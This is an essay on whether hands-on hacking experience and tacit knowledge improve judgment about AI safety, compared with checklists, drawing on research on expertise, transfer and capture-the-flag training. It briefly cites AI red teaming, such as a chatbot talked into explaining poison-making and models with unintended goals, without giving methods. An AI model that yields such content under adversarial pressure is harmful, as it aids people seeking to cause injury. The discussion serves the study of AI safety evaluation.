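# Hands-on experience of breaking systems and judgment about AI safety

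## Tacit knowledge, checklists and the question of transfer

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems pay people to test those systems by acting as someone who wants them to fail, which is usually called red teaming. Some red teamers learned their trade on ordinary software, in security jobs or in capture-the-flag (CTF) hacking contests, where players exploit planted flaws to obtain a hidden string, the flag. AI companies now want red teamers to give an opinion on how dangerous a system is, as well as a list of its flaws.

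The argument for consulting people who have spent years breaking systems is that they have learned something no document holds. An experienced attacker looks at a design and senses where it will fail, often before being able to explain why. A checklist records the failures somebody has already thought of, while a real adversary looks for others. People who have only built systems, or only written policies about them, have rarely felt certain that something was secure and then watched it fail in an afternoon. On this view, a company deciding whether an AI system is safe should give more weight to the opinion of someone who has broken many systems than to a completed checklist. Security professionals call this outlook the security mindset, the habit of looking at any system for ways to make it fail.

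The claim that experience of breaking systems improves judgment about AI safety is plausible, but it covers three tasks that may call for different abilities. Finding failures means making a system do something its designers meant to prevent. Rating risk means estimating how likely and how harmful a known or possible failure is. Judging safety means deciding whether a system is safe enough to use, including when nobody has found a failure. For example, a tester who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison has found a failure. A chemist may be better than a hacker at rating the risk, which depends partly on whether the explanation would help anyone who could not have got it from a library. If forty testers then spend a month on the next version and find no failures, someone must still judge whether it is safe enough to release, and it is not obvious who is good at that.

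### Knowledge that people cannot write down

The hackers' claim rests on an older idea, that skilled people know things they cannot put into words or rules. The chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) gives the examples of cycling and swimming. A person can know how to ride a bicycle and still have no idea how they keep their balance. *The Tacit Dimension* (Polanyi, 1966) contains the often-quoted line "we can know more than we can tell" and illustrates it with people's ability to pick out a familiar face in a crowd without being able to say how.

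Physics is a closer comparison for hacking than cycling is, because hacking is mostly reading and thinking and has a large literature. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins traced how laboratories learned to build a new kind of gas laser, the transversely excited atmospheric (TEA) laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had announced early in 1970. The device was fairly cheap, and anyone who had already built the simple version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their members. He then interviewed people at the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain. Nobody Collins spoke to had got a laser working from written sources alone, including unpublished reports, though several had tried. The successful builders had visited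 or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Two attempts to learn from a go-between who had all the details but had never built a laser failed.

Even the people with working lasers did not know which details mattered. One of them passed on the equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One laboratory found the shapes impossible to make, but another built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to a template, and an American group built one using lengths of aluminium banister rail.

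The study is small, and Collins admitted that tacit knowledge is unusually easy to see in a new experimental field. Competing laboratories had also deliberately left some information out of their published papers. A member of the Canadian group explained that an article should prove you had done something without enabling anyone else to do it. Such ordinary secrecy is also common in hacking, where an unpublished method can be worth money.

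Collins eventually decided that "tacit" had been covering several different things. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, separates three kinds:

- Relational tacit knowledge is tacit for no deep reason. Someone is keeping a secret, or it never occurs to the expert that the learner needs telling.
- Somatic tacit knowledge is knowledge in the body, such as balance on a bicycle. Science could in principle describe it.
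- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and nobody can foresee how to spell it out. A machine can do much of a master baker's work, for example, but the standard for how much a finished loaf may vary belongs to the society the baker lives in.

People usually have all three kinds of tacit knowledge at once, and the three feel the same to the person who has them. By Collins's own later account, much of what the laser builders knew was relational, the kind that people can make explicit piece by piece. This weakens the strongest wording of the hackers' claim, because an attacker who cannot say how they spotted a flaw may still know something that a patient interviewer could draw out and write down.

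Interviewers have drawn out experts' tacit knowledge in other fields. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a 2009 review by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, describes a study of nurses in neonatal intensive care. The nurses could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not say how. Researchers interviewed them about particular incidents and identified the signs they had been responding to. Some of those signs had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A later project confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and turned them into a training programme. The knowledge could be written down, but only because experienced nurses had acquired it first.

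### When a practised intuition deserves trust

Klein had studied people whose intuition works, such as fire commanders, who usually think of a single plan, imagine how it would unfold, and act on it if it seems likely to work. Kahneman had spent his career on experiments in which confident professionals get things wrong. The two expected to disagree about expert intuition but found that they mostly agreed.

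They both start from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation brings up something stored in memory, and that memory supplies the answer. By one estimate, a chess master has stored 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. If intuition is recognition, it can be reliable only if the cues an expert can notice have a stable relationship to what happens next, and the expert has learned that relationship through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Feeling certain doesn't show that these conditions are met, because a skilled intuition and a bad guess can feel exactly alike.

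Finding failures in software comes close to meeting both conditions. A program generally does the same thing when given the same input, and an attacker often knows within seconds whether an attack worked and can try a thousand more times. AI models are less regular because the same request can produce different answers, and because developers keep replacing the models, so a cue learned on one may be misleading on the next. Feedback is still fast, but it is less informative when an attack fails. The attacker can't be sure whether the system was sound or the attempt was clumsy, while a successful attack proves that a flaw exists.

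People who rate risks get much worse feedback. Someone who calls a flaw severe may find out a year later that criminals used it, or may never hear anything. For a kind of harm that has not yet happened, there is no record to learn from. Kahneman and Klein describe professionals, including intelligence analysts, who get plenty of feedback on short-term questions but "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous" feedback on long-term ones. Their success on the short-term questions makes them overconfident on the long-term ones. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill fractionated expertise and think it is normal among professionals. Auditors, for instance, may be good with hard data such as accounts receivable but much less good at noticing signs of fraud. A hacker who has found hundreds of real flaws could easily become overconfident about rating risks in the same way.

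People who judge a system safe may get no feedback on that judgment. A reported break shows they were wrong, but the absence of one may mean that the system is safe, that no capable attacker has tried, or that one has succeeded quietly. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked" for environments where feedback misleads people. Their example is an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients were about to come down with typhoid. The physician checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing between patients, and so spread the disease that confirmed the hunches. A verdict of "safe" can similarly prevent its own correction, because testers stop testing once they hear it.

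Experience could still help here in at least two ways. One is in judging how much a fruitless search proves. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes physicists in Moscow who had measured how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire crystals. For about twenty years, nobody in the West could get a figure nearly as high. Almost any mistake in the experiment makes the reading too low, so a careless team gets a low number repeatedly. Physicists at Glasgow used to do several runs in a morning, see the same figure each time and feel tempted to accept it. A visiting Russian colleague would go on for days, varying the set-up by tiny amounts, before believing such a result. After his second working visit, in June 1999, Glasgow finally got a high reading. Searching for flaws has the same bias, because a poor search keeps finding nothing when it is repeated. Someone who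 has often broken into a system only after many days of trying has some idea of how much several days without success prove.

The same episode is a warning for anyone who hires an impressive expert. The Glasgow group came to believe the Russian figures after a few days in Moscow, long before they had seen a high reading themselves. They kept believing them through months of failure, even when the visitor admitted that the crystal he had left with them was not as good as he had said. Their trust came from watching a person work, and a measurement at Glasgow eventually showed that they were right. There may never be a measurement like that to confirm or refute a judgment that an AI system is safe.

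Experience of breaking systems may also help people judge a test that a system has passed. In 1984 Britain's electricity board crashed a high-speed train into a flask for spent nuclear fuel in front of television cameras, and the flask survived. The board's chairman said that anyone still unconvinced would not be convinced by anything. Collins and Evans report in *Third Wave of Science Studies* that other experts noticed two conditions that made the test easier on the flask. The track ended at the point of impact, so no rails beyond it could pierce the flask, and someone had removed the wheels from the flask's wagon, so they could not dig into the ground and make the impact worse. Television viewers had no way of seeing this. An attacker's job is to imagine the conditions a designer left out, so an attacker might well be quicker than most to notice similar omissions in an AI company's tests.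 Attackers can use this skill to show that a test is weak, but showing that a system is safe takes more.

### Checklists that remind and rules that decide

When hackers complain about checklists, they are often talking about two different kinds. Some are memory aids, which an expert runs through before using their own judgment. Others are scoring rules, which turn the items into a number that determines the decision. Researchers have tested both kinds outside computing, with quite different results.

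The best-known memory aid is the World Health Organization's surgical checklist. It has 19 items, which the operating team confirms aloud at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. The items are basic, such as the patient's identity, known allergies, whether everyone has given their name and role, and whether the sponge count is right. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, compared 3,733 patients treated before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 treated afterwards, at eight hospitals in eight countries. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The study had no control group, so anything else that changed at those hospitals in the same months could have contributed. Besides introducing the checklist, the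 researchers told each site where its care was deficient, visited it, and helped to train the staff.

A larger test came when Ontario pushed all its hospitals to adopt surgical checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 procedures in each period. The adjusted death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The results are compatible with a modest fall in deaths but rule out anything like the halving in the earlier study. The effect may have been smaller because Ontario's hospitals were safer to begin with, or because people tick off a list imposed from above without changing what they do, which is close to what hackers say about security checklists. Neither study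 compared checklists with experience, since surgeons performed the operations with or without a list.

Studies comparing expert judgment with simple scoring rules have mostly found that the rules predict at least as well. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and simple statistical formulas predicted the same outcomes, such as academic success or whether a patient would relapse. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, though they used only part of the information the clinicians had. Grove and colleagues gathered 136 such comparisons in 2000, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology. According to Kahneman and Klein's summary, the formula did better in 63, the clinicians did better in 8, and there was no difference in 65.

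Much of the formulas' advantage comes from their consistency, since people who see the same case twice often judge it differently. In a 1970 experiment, Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians classify patients as psychotic or neurotic from personality-test profiles. He then built a formula for each clinician that imitated how that person seemed to weigh the test's scales. On new cases, the formula was nearly always more accurate than the clinician it imitated.

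It would be rash to conclude that a score should replace the hacker's judgment. Formulas are most useful where cues are weak and nobody can predict very well, but building one requires a reliable measure of the outcome, many similar past cases and some confidence that conditions will not change. Ordinary software flaws are numerous enough that a formula for rating them is conceivable. Serious harm from AI has no such set of past cases, so anyone writing a scoring rule for it has to choose the weights by judgment, and the score still depends on expert opinion. The lack of a good formula doesn't make the expert's intuition any better, and people also predict badly where cues are weak and outcomes are rare.

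Some procedures fall between tacit knowledge and checklists. In Klein's premortem, members of a project team imagine that their plan has already ended in disaster, and each has two minutes to write down why. The instructions fit on an index card, yet they get people who have never attacked anything to ask, as an attacker would, how the plan could fail.

### How far a skill travels

Years of attacking software may produce a reliable skill, but an AI model is a different kind of target, and judging its safety is a different kind of task. Psychologists call the use of a skill in new circumstances transfer. Transfer is near when the new task is much like those the person learned on, and far when it is very different. Researchers have argued about far transfer for a century, partly because they never agreed on what counts as far. In *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?*, Barnett and Ceci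 (2002) tried to fix this by listing the ways a new situation can differ from the old one: the field of knowledge, the physical setting, the time since learning, the purpose of the task, whether the person works alone or with others, and the form the task takes, such as writing or speech. They also distinguished between transferring a fixed procedure and transferring a general principle, and considered whether people must notice for themselves that an old lesson applies.

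Transfer often fails because people don't notice that something they already know applies to a new problem. *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer* (Gick and Holyoak, 1983) discusses experiments in which students read about a general who cannot send his whole army down one mined road to a fortress, so he sends small groups down many roads at once. The students then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays when any ray strong enough to kill it would also kill the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is similar: aim many weak rays at the tumour from different directions. About one student in ten finds it without the story. About three in ten found it after reading the story, and about three quarters did when they were also given a hint that the story might help.

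Simon's account of intuition points the same way. If an expert's quick judgment consists of recognising stored patterns, it is mostly limited to situations that resemble them. Knowing fifty thousand chess positions, for example, doesn't help someone play poker. An optimist could argue that hackers have learned something more general, such as a habit of asking what a designer took for granted, although researchers have had the most trouble demonstrating far transfer for this sort of general habit.

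The sociologists Collins and Evans distinguish contributory expertise, which is enough to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, which is enough to talk usefully with the people who do it. They add a third kind, referred expertise, for managers of large scientific projects, who direct work in fields they have never contributed to. These managers know what contributing involves from their own research in a related science. The term is an analogy with referred pain, such as leg pain caused by an injured back. Collins and Sanders (2007), in *They give you the keys and say 'drive it!'*, used the idea to explain how two directors of such projects made technical decisions that their scientists would respect. Interviews with two directors are better evidence of how such people think they decide than of whether their decisions were good.

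A hacker who assesses an AI system based on past work on software is using referred expertise. Collins and Evans accept this between related sciences, but warn that when the sciences are distant, what scientists believe about each other's fields is "nearly always based on mythologies about science". *Spot the physicist*, a Physics World review of the pair's later book, objected that they had left the concept undeveloped even though they used it to support one of their most controversial conclusions, that scientists have little authority outside their own specialities. The reviewer thought most scientists would insist that studying one part of science closely teaches general lessons about the rest. Neither the reviewer nor Collins and Evans offer a way to measure how far apart two fields are.

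How closely AI safety work resembles hacking depends on the task. An AI model runs on servers, with passwords and permissions like any other software, and hackers already know how to break into those. Persuading a model to ignore its training is less similar, since the attack is written in ordinary language and the target has no source code that spells out its rules. Working out whether a model has goals that its developers never intended is less similar still, and a record of break-ins is weak evidence of skill at this until someone checks it against results on the task. But a hacker who spends two years attacking language models gains first-hand experience and no longer depends on referred expertise to find their failures.

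## How experienced hackers say they find flaws

Most of what researchers know about how skilled hackers find flaws comes from asking them. Hackers usually say they are habitually suspicious and remember many earlier flaws, and many say little about written methods.

### The security mindset

The best-known description of the habit is *The Security Mindset* (Schneier, 2008), a short essay by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier. He and a friend once opened a toy ant farm and found no ants, only a card for the buyer to fill in with an address where the company should post them. The friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would "send a tube of live ants to anyone you tell them to".

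Schneier thinks good security professionals can't help looking for ways to abuse a system. When they walk into a shop, they notice how they might steal from it, and when they vote, they try to work out how to vote twice. When he heard about SmartWater, a liquid that people paint on their valuables to prove ownership, he thought of painting it on someone else's valuables and calling the police. Engineers think about how to make things work, and he blames many insecure voting machines and medical devices on designers who never considered how someone might make them fail.

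The essay presents the security mindset as an aid to finding failures, which is less than its admirers sometimes claim for it. Schneier describes a computer-security course at the University of Washington in which Tadayoshi Kohno had students write security reviews of everyday things. One student had collected her car from a dealership by giving only her last name, and she wondered whether a stranger could do the same. Schneier thought readers could quibble with the rest of her analysis, and he was curious about the dealership's liability and insurance. But he classed those questions as domain expertise, which he considers far easier to teach, and said noticing the problem was what mattered. In his account, rating risk, which includes working out how much a stolen car would cost the dealership, depends on knowledge other than the mindset.

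Several readers replied on his blog that good engineers think about failure all the time. Another reader, Pat Cahalan, answered that engineers mostly consider accidental failures, such as lightning striking a power line, while security professionals consider what an opponent might do on purpose. Cahalan added that it is often better to listen to the engineer, because accidents can be many times more common than attacks. If so, the habit of thinking about what an opponent might do could help people find failures but make them worse at rating risk, because they would overestimate how likely attacks are.

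Fifteen years later, Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues interviewed 21 cybersecurity professionals who strongly identified with a brief description of the mindset for *The security mindset* (2023). They concluded that the mindset has three connected parts: monitoring for anything odd, investigating the oddity to see if it is a security flaw, and evaluating how much the flaw matters in a larger context. At the car dealership, monitoring would be noticing that the attendant asked only for a name. Investigating would be checking whether any name on the list would do, and evaluating would be deciding whether an insured dealership should care. This idea is broader than Schneier's because it includes evaluating a flaw, which is close to rating its risk.

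Schneier wondered how much of the mindset is innate and how much people can learn. Schoenmakers and colleagues found that its three parts develop in different ways, so the answer may differ for each part. Someone could be quick to notice anomalies but poor at telling which ones matter. Kahneman and Klein similarly described professionals who were skilled at some parts of their jobs and overconfident about others.

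The professionals mostly spoke well of the mindset, but they also described pressure on their mental health, tension at work and harm to their personal relationships. Earlier writing had not covered these problems, although some of Schneier's readers had complained of something similar. One wrote that people who heard such an analysis tended to object to the criminal way of thinking and ignore the poor security. These problems make sense if people can't turn the habit off. A habit like that probably also produces false alarms, and interviews with people who value it are a poor way to count them.

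There may also be no single security mindset. Writers on security education have used the phrase to mean noticing anomalies, predicting what an opponent will do and imagining how things might fail, which are different abilities. There is little evidence that a single attitude lets people think like an attacker, and interviews with people who already believe they have it can't provide much. An alternative is to describe several attitudes, each linked to a role in developing a system, and to design courses around those roles. The person who writes a system's requirements would then learn a different attitude from the person who attacks the finished product.

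Emmett Shear, a programmer, wrote in reply to Schneier's essay that he was responsible for both building and security at the company he had founded, and found he couldn't do both on the same day. If the two jobs require separate attitudes, an AI company that hires people for their skill at attacking shouldn't assume they are also good at deciding when a system is safe enough to release.

### Recognition and the Critical Decision Method

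When people describe their general outlook, they may describe the one they would like to have. A doctoral student who had worked with more than 200 hackers tried to avoid this problem in a 2026 study by asking hackers about particular jobs. The student described the study in a post on the website of Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. When asked how they began a job, the hackers kept answering that they had used the application and "kind of knew where to look", but they struggled to explain how they knew.

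The researcher suspected that they were doing what Klein's fire commanders did. In Klein's recognition-primed decision model, a situation reminds an expert of an earlier one, which suggests a single plan, and the expert then imagines carrying it out. This can happen so quickly that the expert doesn't notice making a decision. ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* recounts Klein's first interview with a fire chief, who said he didn't make decisions and just followed protocol. When Klein asked to see the protocol, the chief backed down.

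To get past such answers, the researcher used the Critical Decision Method, an interview technique from cognitive science. Each of 15 recognised experts, drawn from bug bounty hunters, CTF competitors and security consultants, chose one past job. The interviewer then took them through it four times:

1. They built a timeline of what happened.
2. They added the circumstances, such as how far into the job the expert was, whether time was short and whether earlier attempts had come to nothing.
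3. The interviewer asked what had caught the expert's attention, how the surroundings had affected the work and which past experiences had come to mind.
4. The expert imagined how things might have gone differently, including where someone less experienced would have got stuck and why.

Twelve of the 15 experts never mentioned a methodology as a factor in their decisions. They talked about things they had seen before. A former software engineer recognised a type of flaw because he or she had once written code with the same mistake. A CTF player saw that a website's login system followed the same pattern as a contest puzzle, and attacked it in the same way. A consultant concentrated on one area because earlier clients had trouble there with the same supplier's products. The other three mentioned methodologies, but as a way to organise and report their work. They were grateful for what methodologies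 had taught them as beginners.

These accounts fit the recognition model well, but the interviews would probably have produced similar accounts anyway. In the third pass, interviewers ask directly about past experiences, and none of the questions listed in the post is about checklists. The experts also chose which job to discuss, and people asked for a notable job are more likely to pick one with a clever discovery than a week of routine checks that turned up minor flaws. An expert who has run through the same checks for ten years may also do them without thinking of them as a method. That would be the opposite of the fire chief's mistake, since he believed he was following a protocol when he was relying on experience.

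Bugcrowd also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. It sells companies access to a crowd of hackers with varied backgrounds, and the post presents the finding as support for that business. The researcher had believed for years that experts work this way and designed the study to test that belief. The finding may still be right, and a different set of interviews supports part of it.

Defenders also seem to rely on recognition. In *Understanding the Critical Role of Expert Intuition in Cyber Incident Response*, Schaltegger, Ambuehl and colleagues (2025) studied people who defend organisations during cyberattacks. They too concluded that practitioners' expertise has to make up for the limits of formal procedures and tools. If defenders develop a similar intuition from years of responding to attacks, long experience with security failures may be what helps, whether as an attacker or a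 defender. An AI company might then sensibly consult a wider range of people.

### What testers do with checklists

*Understanding Hackers' Work* (Happe and Cito, 2023) reports a larger role for checklists. Its twelve interviewees tested clients' systems for a living, mostly in Central Europe, and had nine years' experience on average. All those who tested websites explored the site by intuition and also worked through an entire checklist or standard. Neither method regularly came first, and testers who had automated the checklist often left it running while they explored by hand.

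The difference from the 2026 study may come from what participants were asked. Happe and Cito asked people to describe how they do a type of job, and a complete description includes the dull parts. The Critical Decision Method focuses on moments when an expert made a decision, which may have little to do with a checklist. A client who pays for a test also wants to know that the tester looked everywhere, while a bounty hunter generally earns money only by finding something. Both accounts can therefore be accurate, since testers can use a checklist to avoid missing an area and their experience to decide where to spend extra time.

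How much of each a job needs depends on the system. Everyone who tested internet-connected devices worked with industry standards and checklists. In power plants and other industrial sites, where a careless test could do physical damage, testers and clients may first hold a workshop to agree on which scenarios to try, and the testers then try only those. Red teamers get a goal, such as reaching a particular server, and don't aim to cover everything. Happe and Cito cite an earlier study of penetration-testing methodologies, which found that only one was widely used and that testers ignored its advice to work in a structured way. So hackers' complaints about written methods may partly be about documents that few of them follow.

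When the interviewers asked where intuition came from, testers mentioned earlier jobs, capture-the-flag contests, knowing the client and having written similar software themselves. One looked for mistakes he used to make when programming in C and C++. Several became suspicious whenever a website let users upload files, because they thought the feature was hard to build securely. One admitted it would sound esoteric, but believed in "some organ that tingles" when an operation looked wrong.

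Much of this intuition seems to involve building a mental model of how the software should behave, then looking for anything that makes it behave differently. Website testers said they spent most of their time on authorisation, the rules about who may see what. They ask the client for accounts with different levels of access and check whether one user can reach another's data. If nobody has written the rules down, they infer them from experience and from how the site responds. Even then, a result such as an error message may be a sign of a flaw, a working filter or a harmless bug, and the tester has to decide which before choosing what to try next.

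Written guidance could cover a good deal of this. A checklist could include looking hard at file uploads and testing every type of account against every other. This is what Collins called relational knowledge, which goes unwritten because nobody has asked for it. How a particular site ought to behave is harder to write down in advance, because the tester works it out during the job.

Experience can also go out of date. Several website testers complained that a family of attacks common ten years earlier had become rare because modern programming frameworks block it by default. Some were thinking of moving to another speciality. All twelve said they had to keep learning. Remembering past flaws is therefore most useful while developers keep making the same mistakes, and AI developers change their systems faster than most developers do.

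The interviews contain little about deciding that a system is safe. A standard penetration test lasts five to ten days, and a red-team exercise lasts thirty or more. On internal networks, testers sometimes gain full administrative control early, record it and keep attacking until the agreed time is up. On industrial systems, they often run out of time before they can decipher an unfamiliar protocol. Testers who work like this get plenty of practice at finding failures in a fixed time, but much less at deciding whether they have searched enough, because the contract usually sets when they stop.

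### Comparing hackers with other testers

Interviewing only experts can't show what sets them apart. *A Human-Centric Approach to Software Vulnerability Discovery* (Votipka, 2020) includes a comparison, first published in 2018, between hackers and professional software testers, who look for bugs of every kind and usually know less about security. Votipka found that both groups follow the same process when searching for flaws but differ in the variety of security experiences that guide them.

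This result casts some doubt on the idea of a special hacker mindset. Schneier thought the way of thinking was harder to teach than the knowledge. But if testers already search the same way hackers do, they mostly lack exposure to many kinds of flaw, which a company could provide. Votipka drew a similar conclusion and went on to study security exercises as a way to give people that experience.

It also helps to explain how experts can work through recognisable stages without ever mentioning a methodology. Two people may follow the same steps, with or without a guide, and notice different things at each step because they have seen different flaws. But hackers and testers differ in more than experience. Votipka lists knowledge of the underlying system, access to its developers and motivation as other influences on the search. Someone who hunts flaws for enjoyment or for a bounty may persist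 for longer than someone with a release date to meet. A comparison of two existing groups can't separate these influences, so it doesn't prove that more experience would turn a tester into a hacker.

For another part of the thesis, Votipka held observational interviews with reverse engineers, who work out what a program does without its source code. They begin with an overview of the program, scan its components for anything interesting, then run experiments on particular parts. The analysis tracked their questions and hypotheses, along with "beacons", which are recognisable features that hint at what a piece of code is for.

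Recognition is useful in this kind of work because the engineer can use experiments to test the guesses that beacons prompt. A hacker with mediocre intuition can still find flaws by testing many guesses, since most wrong ones waste only time.

### How far the interviews can be trusted

Most of these studies rely on memory, which is a weakness. People explaining a past success know how it ended, and may remember one confident hunch when they had several bad ones. Interviewers using the Critical Decision Method reduce this problem by establishing the timeline before asking for reasons, but the timeline also comes from the interviewee's memory.

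Selection may be a bigger problem, because researchers recruited people who were recognised experts, had years of experience or identified with the mindset. Hackers who trusted their instincts and found nothing are less likely to be in such a sample, even if their instincts felt the same to them. Happe and Cito point out that a related bias can affect individual experts, who may find flaws in certain areas because they look there, and miss many elsewhere. Once somebody finds a flaw in one area, other people pay that area more attention and often find more. An expert who favours one area would therefore keep seeing that choice confirmed.

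None of the studies compares how many flaws hackers find by intuition with how many they find by following a written procedure. To do that, researchers would need to give the same systems to experienced hackers working freely and to similar hackers following a procedure, and know which flaws were there so they could count the ones each group missed. Without such a count, the fact that twelve of fifteen experts never mention a methodology is evidence about how experts explain their decisions. They might have found more or fewer flaws with a checklist.

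Recording hackers at work can at least spare researchers from relying on the hackers' memories. SRI, an American research institute, ran two in-person sessions with each participant in a study of how attackers think. It kept data from a practice network alongside the interview transcripts, so researchers can compare what an attacker claims to have done with what the network recorded. On a much larger scale, *Evidence of Cognitive Biases in Capture-the-Flag Cybersecurity Competitions* (2025) uses more than 500,000 logged submissions from picoCTF, an educational contest platform, to look for systematic errors in attackers' decisions.

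Earlier work had suggested that attackers are prone to at least two such errors. One is the sunk-cost fallacy, persisting with an approach because of the effort already put into it. The other is availability bias, judging something likely because it comes easily to mind. Some of Happe and Cito's testers said that a flaw they had recently read about would catch their attention during a job and prompt further research. That may be useful recognition or availability bias, and the tester probably can't tell which. Logs can help to separate the two because they include failed attempts that nobody would choose to describe in an interview, although on an educational platform many of those attempts come from people who are still learning.

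## What capture-the-flag training teaches

Some of the testers Happe and Cito interviewed said capture-the-flag contests had helped form their intuition. Contests might also quickly give beginners the varied experience of flaws that Votipka found that ordinary testers lack. Researchers can study contests more easily than careers because every player faces the same tasks and a computer keeps score.

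### Three formats and a sample puzzle

CTF contests go back to the hacker conference DEF CON in the mid-1990s, according to *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026). Universities and companies now use them to teach, to train staff and to assess skill. Most follow one of three formats:

- On a puzzle board, which players usually call a Jeopardy contest after the television quiz, people choose from a list of separate puzzles in categories such as cryptography or forensics. Each flag earns points.
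- In an attack-and-defence contest, every team runs an identical copy of a system that contains flaws. Teams attack each other's copies while repairing their own.
- In a defence-only contest, teams protect a system and never attack anyone. Professionals, often from the military or government agencies, do something similar on a larger scale in what *KYPO4INDUSTRY* (2020) calls cyber defence exercises.

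A beginner's puzzle from digital forensics illustrates how a puzzle board works. The player downloads a file with no extension in its name, so the computer can't match it to a program. Most file types begin with a few characteristic bytes, called the file signature. The player looks up the first bytes online, learns that the file is a picture, and opens it to find the flag. The player then enters the flag on the contest website, which awards the points immediately.

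A player who solves a capture-the-flag puzzle about files learns a fact about files and perhaps a habit of distrusting labels. The feedback is immediate and clear, which Kahneman and Klein thought a trustworthy intuition needs. But the player knows from the start that somebody has put a flag where a player can reach it. People who spend three hours on a puzzle without success conclude that they have missed something, and they are right unless the puzzle is faulty. Someone judging whether a real system is safe must take seriously the possibility that there is nothing to find, and puzzles give no practice at that.

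Puzzles also vary widely in how closely they resemble real work. *Cybench* (2024), which collects 40 tasks from four contests to test how well AI models hack, describes some puzzles as toys and others as accurate simulations of professional hacking. Two people who have entered the same number of contests may therefore have practised quite different things.

Capture-the-flag (CTF) contests concentrate on technical knowledge such as cryptography and network security, and neglect human aspects such as social engineering, which means tricking people into helping an attacker. *Effectiveness of CTF education* (Meinsma, Barjas and colleagues, 2022) attributes this finding to a 2020 analysis of CTF puzzle topics by Švábenský and colleagues. Curriculum guidelines for computing degrees include those human aspects. Meinsma and colleagues also cite a survey of national contests in the European Union,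 very few of which seemed to teach law, policy or ethics. The gap could matter for testing AI models, since talking a chatbot out of its training looks more like social engineering than cryptography. Rating the risk of a flaw also requires some knowledge of what people would do with it.

### Enjoyment, confidence and skill

Writers on education often make large claims for contests. *Beyond the Flag* (2026), on contests in schools, concludes that they teach skills that transfer to professional settings, and quotes a study as finding that students can "seamlessly use [new skills] in real-world situations". The other result it gives from that study is that students on a multi-session course solved more than 70% of their CTF tasks on average. This is near transfer at best, because the lessons were also about CTF.

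A contest could be said to work if players enjoyed it, felt more confident afterwards, knew more facts, solved similar puzzles better or did better at work. Researchers have mostly measured the first few, because they can do so with a questionnaire. Even results about enjoyment can be hard to interpret. For example, a much-cited 2017 paper discussed by Meinsma and colleagues found that students who reported understanding more also reported enjoying themselves more. The paper is said to show that CTF games make students more engaged, but this correlation doesn't show that the game increased understanding or enjoyment.

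*RedTeam at Michigan Tech* (Cai and Zhang, 2026) is a typical study of confidence. It covers a student hacking club that trains weekly and enters national contests. Fifteen active members rated their current skills and, in retrospect, their skills before joining. Average ratings rose in all nine areas. On a five-point scale, vulnerability analysis rose from 1.67 to 3.30, and solving technical problems in a team from 1.93 to 3.53. Members also agreed strongly that the club had made them better at approaching unfamiliar technical problems. If true, that would be far transfer, but nobody tested them on one. There was also no comparison group, and people who have given up an evening a week to a club have some reason to remember themselves as worse before they joined.

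Votipka, Zhang and Mazurek, in *HackEd*, compared 31 popular online hacking exercises with principles from research on learning and interviewed the organisers of 15 of them. They checked, for instance, whether an exercise adapts to a player's experience, whether later puzzles build on earlier ones, what feedback players get and whether anything encourages them to apply a lesson elsewhere. An exercise with these features is more likely to teach well, but a review of designs can't show how much players learned. In an early summary of the project, also called *HackEd*, Zhang, Votipka and Mazurek (2020) wrote that there was limited evidence that hacking exercises work as education.

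### The Hague study

Meinsma and colleagues at The Hague University of Applied Sciences tried to measure learning during a contest. Their report is on the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre's website. They ran the same three-day puzzle-board contest twice, first nationally for Dutch schools and then for computer-science students at Fontys University of Applied Sciences. The contests had more than 100 participating accounts, but only 17 players in the first and 19 in the second let the researchers use their data.

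The contest had six subjects, including botnets, digital forensics and ethical hacking. On each of the three days, each subject had a practical challenge and a quiz question on the same topic, making 18 pairs. On the first day of forensics, for example, players had to identify files by their signatures and, in the quiz, give the term for the identifying information at the start of a file. The pairs let the researchers compare what players knew with what they could do, and the researchers hoped that measuring both over three days would reveal growth.

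They found no clear evidence of it. Players solved more tasks on the first day than on the third, and some solved fewer each day. Only two improved from the second day to the third, and neither had improved from the first to the second.

The players may have learned something even though their scores fell. The researchers meant all the tasks to be easy, but some probably got harder. The forensics challenges, for example, went from identifying a file to recovering files from a damaged disk image. Players may also have got tired or lost interest. To detect improvement, the researchers would have needed equally difficult tasks each day, and they thought improvement would take much longer than three days to appear.

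The contest software also logged only the answers that players submitted. A correct flag could come from something the player had learned that morning or known for years, a lucky guess, or a friend, and several people may have shared one account. Meinsma and colleagues concluded that a puzzle-board contest measures about as much as a written exam does. Both record whether someone got the answer, but not how or when they learned it.

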